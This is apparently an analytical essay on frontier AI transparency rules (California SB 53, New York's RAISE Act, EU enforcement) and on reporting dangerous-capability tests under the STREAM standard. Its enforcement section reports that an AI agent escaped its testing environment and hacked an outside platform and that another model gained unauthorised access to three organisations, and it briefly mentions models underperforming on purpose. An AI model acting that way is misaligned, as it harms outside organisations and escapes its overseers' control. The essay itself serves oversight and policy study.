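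SB 53 gains force from the framework that each large developer must publish and follow. If the framework promises an external test before every release, a company that skips the test breaks the law. The law makes such promises binding, but each company still chooses how much to promise. The framework must address ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties, but a company worried about lawsuits can address them vaguely. It can also weaken an existing promise, though if the change is material, it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

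The law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere belief alone does not excuse a careless claim. A summary could well be misleading if it gave only the reassuring half of a test result, but probably not just because it was short.

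### Redactions and confidential summaries

SB 53 lets developers redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify what it redacted, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers can therefore usually see that something is missing and why. But the rule applies only to information removed from a document, so a developer that writes only a brief summary has little to redact.

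Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They could cover an unreleased system such as Anthropic's Model 2, which would not need a transparency report. When a transparency report is required, state officials do not automatically receive a fuller version of it.

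Officials learn more than the public in both the EU and California, but about different things. In the EU, the AI Office reads the full account of a released model, and the public may get a summary. In California, the public can read the same report on a released model as officials, but only officials receive the required summaries on internal use.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's seven items, four summaries, system-card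 option, redaction rules and ban on false statements almost word for word.

New York's law differs from California's mostly in its requirements outside the report itself. In California a framework describes how a developer "approaches" the required subjects, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Developers will send their summaries on internal use to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. They will also have to report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs.

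The amendment made New York's law milder. It cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for a later one from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report violations. These employees may be the best placed to notice that a published summary is misleading, so New York has given up a useful check.

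SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

Federal law could change these state duties, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York also allow their agencies to accept a federal standard in place of state incident reporting. Neither state allows this for the transparency report, so a developer that followed a federal standard for incident reporting would still have to publish one.

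| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Model description and specification, reasons for proceeding, risk analysis, test results with samples, safeguards, external reports | Seven basic items; large developers add four summaries on catastrophic risk | Same as California |
| Reader | AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public; state officials get separate summaries on internal use | Same split as California |
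| Redaction | AI Office version: only as national security laws require. Public version: removals to protect safeguards and commercial information | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal duties, with an explanation | Same as California |
| Deadline | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment, from 1 January 2027 |
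| Penalty | Under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large developers |

The EU's maximum penalty is much larger than California's. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the EU maximum would be €600 million. California's maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. Smaller frontier developers in both states must publish the seven basic items, but they do not face these civil penalties if they fail to.

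### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. It can request information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose the fines shown in the table, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out the procedures for testing models and for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not enough.

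The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55 of the Act, one of the two articles on which Commitment 7 is based. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. A complete Model Report would already cover the protections against theft and the evaluators' access.

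Accounts of the requests differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman who said more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv gives the same figure for copyright questions only. It quotes Virkkunen as saying that the request for safety information did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. The safety questions may therefore have gone to fewer companies.

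In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Euronews, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has confirmed that requests went to providers of the most advanced models, without naming the companies.

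The case raises the question of which stages of a model's development and use the law covers. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the Act's research exemption applies to testing. Samwald and colleagues took a broader view in the Code, whose signatories agree to assess risks throughout development and to report serious incidents at any stage. But a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have little legal power to act on an accident during testing, unless the accident involves a model already on the market or gives the developer a reason to update its report on a similar model.

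Requests for information are an early stage of enforcement. If a company does not answer, the Commission can issue a further request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to respond. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties.

### How much detail the law should require

SB 53 does not specify how much detail a summary needs, so a large developer might be able to comply with a few lines. The company could write that it had assessed the model under its framework, that the model had stayed below every threshold, that one outside firm had helped, and that senior staff had reviewed the safeguards. That would touch on all four summaries, but a reader could check almost none of it. A court might consider such a report inadequate.

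The legislature's findings support this objection. Lawmakers wrote that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently, and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting. SB 53 made reporting mandatory but did little to standardize it, so two companies can summarize different tests, at different levels of detail, against thresholds each defined for itself.

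Singer and colleagues defend flexible rules, arguing that early rules may lock in policies that do not work, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. Frontier companies have much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which can inform later laws. Government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies report. Two of the report's writers have since moved to organisations directly affected by the law, one to Anthropic and one to California's Office of Emergency Services, though this does not affect whether their argument is sound.

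The argument is stronger for test methods than for report contents. If lawmakers had named a particular biology test in 2025, they might have tied developers to one that soon became too easy for new models. A duty to state which version of a model the company tested, how it drew out the model's ability and how close the result came to the threshold would not become outdated so quickly. The EU's Code takes roughly this approach, letting developers choose suitable methods but requiring them to explain how they ran and scored each test. California could not simply make all of that material public, since details of weapons tests might help someone misuse a model. The EU reduces this danger by keeping the full report confidential, but this limits public scrutiny.

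Flexible rules also depend on verification, and SB 53 provides little. The law does not itself give any state body the power to test a model or routinely demand the full assessments behind a summary. Officials must rely mainly on incident reports, the summaries on internal use, and employees who come forward. Singer and colleagues accept that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Until it does, readers of a short summary have to trust the developer on the points they would want to check.

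New York's new office can adopt regulations and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could demand fuller summaries without a new law. SB 53 gives no California agency an equivalent power over transparency reports. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

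## Reporting dangerous-capability tests so that readers can check them

Dangerous-capability tests use proxies to measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from November 2026, scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. The expert baseline is 21.6%, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside evaluator that specialises in biological risk.

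The two figures are hard to interpret without more detail. In the version of the test that SecureBio recommends, a question can have several correct answers and only the complete set counts, which helps explain why experts score so low. SecureBio also left refused questions out of the calculation. If a model refused 20 of 100 questions and answered 48 of the other 80 correctly, its score would be 60%, although a user would have received only 48 correct answers. SecureBio points out that such scores do not show how much help users can get with the normal safeguards on.

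### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that readers need about a dangerous-capability test. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It is not sufficient for uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance, or for red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out dangerous material.

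STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for reaching a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, so that readers have the evidence in one place. A developer that splits its evidence between documents, as Anthropic does with its system cards and Risk Reports, could therefore lose points for evidence it has published elsewhere.

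The first group, threat relevance, has three criteria. The developer describes who might misuse the model, what kind of weapon they might make and which ability would help them. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree tries to synthesise a dangerous pathogen. Laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such people, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant. The same test would matter less for a government programme with its own virologists.

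The developer also states which scores would be evidence for or against the ability. In another sample text, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A model that scores below 60% very likely lacks the ability, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, so further tests are needed. The developer must disclose whether it set the threshold before or after seeing the results, because a developer that has seen them could choose a threshold that the model happens to pass. Under the last criterion in the group, the developer gives a sample question with an answer and says whether the question is typical. The EU's Code goes further and requires random samples, but only the AI Office receives them.

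The second group covers how the testers built and graded the test. It includes the number of questions, the answer format, the scoring rule, and how the testers wrote and checked the grading criteria. If people graded the answers, readers need to know who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If another model did, readers need to know which one and whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or other models. A lenient grader can raise every score, and when graders often disagree, a gap of a few points between two models may mean little.

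The third group covers elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. The developer names the exact version it tested, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and other techniques it used. Safeguards can change the results. In one test, SecureBio measured whether an agent could get past the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, while the versions with full safeguards refused every request.

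The software around a model can matter as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts models in unfamiliar environments, but 99% with a new "harness", the layer that connects the model to the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes both figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't involve weapons, but a weapons test run with a poor harness could underestimate a model's abilities just as badly.

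The fourth group covers model performance. The developer reports typical and best scores, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other test conditions. The fifth group covers the baseline against which these results are compared. If the baseline is human, the developer describes the participants, how it recruited them and the conditions in which they worked, because a model can more easily outscore people who are tired or rushed. If the developer could not use a human baseline, it explains why and offers another comparison.

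Under the sixth group of criteria, which covers interpretation, the developer links its overall conclusion to the evidence and describes the results that would have changed its mind. It also makes predictions about the performance of models in the near future that readers can check later. The last two criteria concern the time allowed for interpreting the results before release and any notable disagreements about them. That time can be short, as when SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, four days before the model's release. Reporting disagreements would fill the gap in OpenAI's account of its Safety Advisory Group's finding on o3 and o4-mini.

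STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test if it described the test well enough for others to see the flaws. The points are also a crude measure, since a developer loses as many points for failing to predict future performance as for failing to say which safeguards were on.

### What failed attempts can show

Suppose a model fails a task in 20 independent trials. It might seem safe to conclude that the model cannot do the task, but a model that succeeds occasionally could also fail 20 times in a row. To find out how high its true success rate *p* could be, set the probability of 20 straight failures at 5%:

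(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If a model fails all 20 trials of a task, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 14%. If it fails all 100 of 100 trials, the bound is about 3%. The observed success rate is 0% in both cases, so readers also need the number of trials.

The success rate on a single attempt can also understate the danger, because an attacker can try again. At a 10% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

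The two effects compound. If the true rate were at the 14% bound, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed about 78% of the time. If testers ran 100 trials without a success, that chance would still be about 26% at the new, lower bound. They would need about 585 trials without a success to bring it below 5%.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but often they are not. An average of 10% could mean that the model solves every task one time in ten, or that it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. In the second case, making ten attempts would not help the attacker. Results for each task, or a score for the best of several attempts, would distinguish the two cases. Extra attempts also help only someone who can recognise a success. A hacker can run attack code and see whether it works, but someone following a laboratory procedure may need weeks to find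 out.

OpenAI uses this kind of measure when it tests safeguards. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model passes a test of repeated jailbreak attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The card gives the pass rate for different numbers of attempts, so readers can see how protection weakens as an attacker keeps trying. The same approach would suit tests of dangerous abilities.

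### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were relatively detailed for the time. All three had helped write STREAM, and they accept that others could reasonably score the reports differently.

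For most tests, two researchers independently scored the reporting and wrote down their reasons, though the Gemini report had only one initial scorer. All three researchers then discussed the judgements, usually reaching consensus and occasionally voting. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the scores.

At most 23 of the 28 criteria normally apply to one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Reed and colleagues found that, across the three reports, developers had met 16 of the 23 at least partly, and eight fully, for at least one test. No single test came close to 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google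 DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

These scores are now out of date. The developers wrote the reports before STREAM came out, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Their examples of how a missing detail can change the meaning of a result remain more relevant than the scores.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its capabilities had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts took a harder version of the test, in which they had to find every correct answer, while Gemini had to choose only one.

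The answer format also affected OpenAI's results. In the single-answer version of the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to show the improvement. OpenAI had named the format in its report, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this was hardly concealment. But a reader who did not know about the harder version could easily have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

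Anthropic's report on Claude 4 covered a test of 33 private questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions called for simple facts or detailed planning. The test was also too small to reliably distinguish a mediocre model from a fairly good one. For a model that gets about half of the 33 questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 17 percentage points in either direction.

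None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. They included no sample questions from the benchmarks, no full account of elicitation, and no statement of what evidence would have overturned their conclusions. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but had not explained how a different combination of results would change its overall judgement.

### The biology tests in the GPT-6.2 system card

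OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its biology tests into three classes: tests for the High threshold, tests for the Critical threshold, and "additional informational assessments". Readers can see which results OpenAI relies on for each conclusion, as STREAM's first group requires. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, both reach the High threshold for biology and chemistry, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

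Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an unusual test in which the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The description gives the number of items, their source and the answer format, all of which belong to STREAM's second group.

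Bio-Probe is less directly linked to a threat. OpenAI calls it exploratory and presents it as a way to see whether a model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test. With only 21 items, luck can also affect the score substantially. If each prediction counted simply as right or wrong, someone tossing a coin would get 14 or more right about 9% of the time. A baseline is essential here too, because if 15 of the 21 hypotheses turned out to be correct, a model that always predicted success would score 71% without using any knowledge of biology.

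In EUREKA-Bench, another exploratory test, the model has to develop new methods for computational biology. OpenAI measures how accurately each method predicts held-out results and grades its novelty separately. The accuracy score is fairly objective, but grading novelty requires judgement, so STREAM's questions about graders and their agreement matter much more for the novelty score.

OpenAI also includes a simulated laboratory test by Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out work that would take several weeks in a real laboratory, including modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms and recovering from mistakes, with no human guidance once a run had begun. STREAM asks which scores would count for or against a dangerous ability, and OpenAI candidly writes that it does not yet have a threshold for concern. This leaves readers unsure how to interpret the result. The simulation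 assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it is more relevant to a well-funded organisation than to a novice group with $15,000.

Mowshowitz observes that scores on the High-level tests fell slightly from those of earlier models, while scores on the Critical-level tests rose slightly overall. SecureBio's results were also mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on VCT and did better on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. Separate sets of tests therefore suggest no large jump in biological ability. Changes of a few points are harder to interpret. SecureBio ran VCT at least ten times per model, which evens out the randomness in a model's answers, but the score still depends on which questions are in the test. More reassuringly, the score was about the same on a revised version of VCT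 that is harder to pass by using shortcuts.

OpenAI has also made its answer formats clearer since the o3 report. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) includes "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" and "ProtocolQA Open-Ended". Readers can tell from the names that these are not multiple-choice tests with one correct answer.

### Details that could help an attacker

Some of the information readers need to check a test could also help someone misuse the model. A sample question may reveal which change to a pathogen would make it more dangerous, and a full account of elicitation may show how to get around a model's refusals. Developers may also have commercial reasons to keep their elicitation methods secret. Reed and colleagues suggest that such concerns could explain why none of the three reports from 2025 included sample questions or full details of elicitation.

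Redaction solves part of the problem. McCaslin and colleagues give a mock question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and about 1,000 words of the answer blacked out. Readers can still see that the question calls for a complete laboratory plan and is of average difficulty for the test. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models and make the test too easy, which is known as contamination, but a single example adds little to that risk.

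STREAM allows attestation for details that redaction cannot make safe to publish. The developer gives the full information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. STREAM then does not penalise the developer for leaving the details out. Readers have to trust the independent body instead of checking the details, so the statement should make clear what the body saw and concluded.

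OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 contains a weaker form of this compromise. Turner quotes its account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to obtain sensitive information about biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because they might draw attention to dangerous ideas, but it published the experts' overall verdict that the model was weak at coming up with new threats. The experts had run the test themselves, so their verdict was not an independent review. They had also kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate someone without specialised knowledge, so the result is little evidence of what a virologist could obtain with carefully chosen questions.

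In cybersecurity, ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A developer can describe such a test fairly openly because the flaws are already known, but a model may have come across them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws found in the previous three months. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench without production safeguards, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra's score is perfect, ExploitBench cannot measure any further improvement.

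The most relevant evidence is much harder to publish. Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that one way a model can reach its Critical threshold in cybersecurity is by being able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A convincing example would be a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, which the developer should keep secret. Once the software's maker has fixed the flaw, the developer can usually publish the example. Biology has no real equivalent of a software update, so waiting a few months does much less to make a dangerous biological method safe to describe.

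However, the danger of misuse explains only some of the gaps in safety reports. Security is a poor reason to omit the number of questions in a test, the margin of error, the rate at which graders agreed or the average score of human experts, because nobody could use these details to build a weapon. Reed and colleagues note that developers could often add such information by summarising the paper that introduced the benchmark.

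### Making results comparable

In their study with McCaslin, Reed and Righetti of GovAI recommend several ways to make biological assessments easier to compare. Developers could use STREAM as a checklist and adopt one another's best practices. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human baselines but no confidence intervals. A developer that changes a standard benchmark should say so and explain how the change might affect the scores. OpenAI did this well in 2025 for ProtocolQA, when it replaced multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones.

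Reed and colleagues also recommend that, before testing, developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk than expected. They accept that no fixed formula can replace expert judgement, particularly when the tests are still changing, so they would not make the set binding. A developer could revise its interpretation as it learned more, but it would have to do so publicly, and readers would know what it had originally expected.

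Comparisons over time need similar care. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that its scores on tests of harmful requests are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change, so it prints older models' scores alongside the new ones. Biology results should also include older models' scores, since a change of answer format was enough to hide the difference between o1 and o3.

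The EvalCard, designed by Dhar and colleagues, is one of two similarly named proposals for standardising how evaluations in general are reported. Besides safety results, it lists the types of input and output tested, the languages, and the prompting method and metric behind each score. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to provide a way to challenge their claims, with a named team responsible for answering and published deadlines. STREAM does not require this. The sample EvalCard for OLMo 2, a small open model, gives a safety score of 80.6 but lists the metric as "N.A", so it is unclear what the score means.

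The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues are records in a database that covers many models. Each score has a place in a hierarchy with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. In one of their examples, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced section of a benchmark called MATH-500. Under this system, the two versions of the virology test would have separate entries. The cards also include warnings when important settings are missing, only one organisation has reported a result, or organisations report different scores.

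| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Chemical and biological benchmarks in one report | Evaluations of one model | Public results for thousands of models |
| Who supplies the information | Developer or outside evaluator | Developer | Mostly software, from existing sources |
| Most useful for | Judging whether a score supports a claim about risk | Seeing quickly what a developer tested and how | Checking whether scores are repeatable and comparable |
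| Main weakness for severe risks | Version 1 covers only one risk area and one type of test | No thresholds or human baselines | Little to collect when tests are private |

STREAM is the most useful of the three for readers of safety reports because its criteria include which threat a test represents and which score would matter. The other two would help readers more with public benchmarks than with private tests such as Bio-Probe.

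Reuel and colleagues used their system to audit about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported scores on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. When a developer and a third party had both reported on the same test, the third parties had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and the developers had filled in none. Most of these benchmarks are unrelated to weapons, so developers probably omit test conditions more out of habit than for security.

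## From test results and safeguards to the decision to release

A developer can justify releasing a model in two ways. It can argue that the model is below a capability threshold, so the developer's framework requires no further safeguards. Or it can accept that the model has reached the threshold, or might have, and argue that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Developers often have to make both arguments in a single report, because a model can be above one threshold and below the next.

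A developer that is confident in its safeguards has less reason to measure capability carefully. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains that once it has the protections for a threshold in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed it, so the company may discuss the question in less detail. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has CB-1 capability, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It therefore treats models as having it as a precaution, and did so even for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it makes the case for release depend on the safeguards. If a filter is weaker than Anthropic believed, the company has no finding of low capability to support the release.

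### What a test score can rule out

The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments* defines these assessments as procedures for determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. Tests can more easily show that a model lacks such a capability than that it has one.

Suppose a dangerous project has several steps, and someone relies on a model for all of them. The model's chance of completing the project cannot be higher than its chance of completing the hardest step:

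P(whole project) ≤ min(P(step 1), P(step 2), …, P(step *n*))

If the model succeeds at laboratory troubleshooting 2% of the time, it completes the project at most 2% of the time, however good it is at everything else. If it succeeds at troubleshooting 95% of the time, it could complete the project anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time, because it may always fail at another step. A model that succeeded at each of ten steps 80% of the time would complete all ten only about 11% of the time, if the steps were independent and it could not correct its mistakes.

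A low score is strong evidence that a model is safe only if the tested skill is necessary to cause harm. An experienced chemist may not need a model's help with technique, and a novice may get that help from another tool. The testers must also have drawn out the model's full ability, and the model must not have underperformed on purpose.

As models improve, developers lose this kind of evidence. A test is "saturated" when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule out a capability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have saturated. Anthropic still rates the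 risk from automated research as low, but the commentary finds the company noticeably less sure of this.

A developer in this position can build a harder test, assume that the model has reached the threshold, or ask experts. Anthropic relied mainly on experts for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Most of its automated tests of AI research had saturated, so it surveyed 16 employees. None thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

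Such a survey is valuable because the staff use the model every day on the work that the threshold is about, which no benchmark fully reproduces. But the 16 colleagues' answers are not independent, since they see the same results, talk to one another and work for a company that wants to release the model. Readers also cannot examine the reasons behind the experts' conclusions.

Outside readers were uneasy about the decisions from this period. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but thought Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking down. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Neither criticism shows that the release was a mistake, but when the published reasons for a decision are too weak, outsiders have to rely on the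 developer's judgement.

### Weapons and AI research in the Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 contains both kinds of argument. On weapons, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capability and gives it the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It argues that it can rule out the higher threshold, CB-2.

Anthropic infers that Opus 5.5 still could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It bases this on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. The inference is sound if those weaknesses are in skills that developing a new weapon requires.

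Readers cannot check whether those skills are essential. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. The team would presumably include competent scientists, who might make up for some of the model's weaknesses.

The conclusion is also open to doubt because Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and a model only modestly different from it cannot be much more certain to be below the threshold. Anthropic made a similar comparison in July, when it judged Opus 5 to be below CB-2 partly because Claude Mythos 5 was stronger. Opus 5 had matched Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly beaten it on some, so Anthropic relied on additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still ahead.

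Comparisons like these save work, but small increases can add up. If each of five successive models scored four points higher than the last on a test, each increase might look modest, but the fifth model would be 20 points above the starting point. It therefore helps to check how far a model is from the threshold as well as how far it is from the previous model.

For AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of its own work that is due to AI. Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show such a doubling, and that Opus 5.5 is at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in this area but far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. The evidence in the Mythos 5.1 card includes an internal test called CoBench, broader measures of acceleration, the trend in an index of overall capability, and a description of how the model falls short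 of human researchers.

A doubling of the overall pace is harder to reach than it may seem to a programmer whose own work has become much faster. Suppose coding takes up half the time in a research project, and AI makes it ten times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

which is still less than a doubling. Experiments that must run for a fixed time and decisions that need a meeting limit the gain. This is a good reason to measure the pace of the whole company instead of asking employees how much faster they feel.

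However, Anthropic has to estimate how quickly it would have progressed without AI before it can attribute a speed-up to AI. Nobody can observe that rate, and the company may also have hired people and bought more computing power in the same period. Anthropic also has to decide how long a doubling must last to count as sustained. Readers cannot repeat these estimates because they depend on confidential information about the company's work.

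*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who examined Anthropic in October 2026 judged that it was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. This suggests that the company was close enough to its marker for the choice of measure to matter. It does not contradict the Opus 5.5 card, because the assessment came later and well-specified tasks are only part of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

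### Cybersecurity and alignment in the Opus 5.5 card

In cybersecurity, Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 5.5 depends on safeguards. The model performed at least as well as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card, though Anthropic sees no sign that the model can develop new kinds of attack. Its safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5. Anthropic found them about as hard to get around as those on Fable 5.1 and has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The company concludes that it can offer Opus 5.5 to the general public, although it limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations.

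The policy is a compromise. Any user may ask the model to look for flaws in source code, which helps programmers secure their own software, but the filters still block searches for flaws in compiled programs. Attackers more often need to search compiled programs because they rarely have the source code. When Anthropic adopted this policy for Opus 5, the model was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. Opus 5.5 has no such gap with Mythos 5.1, so its filters have to prevent more harm than those on Opus 5 did.

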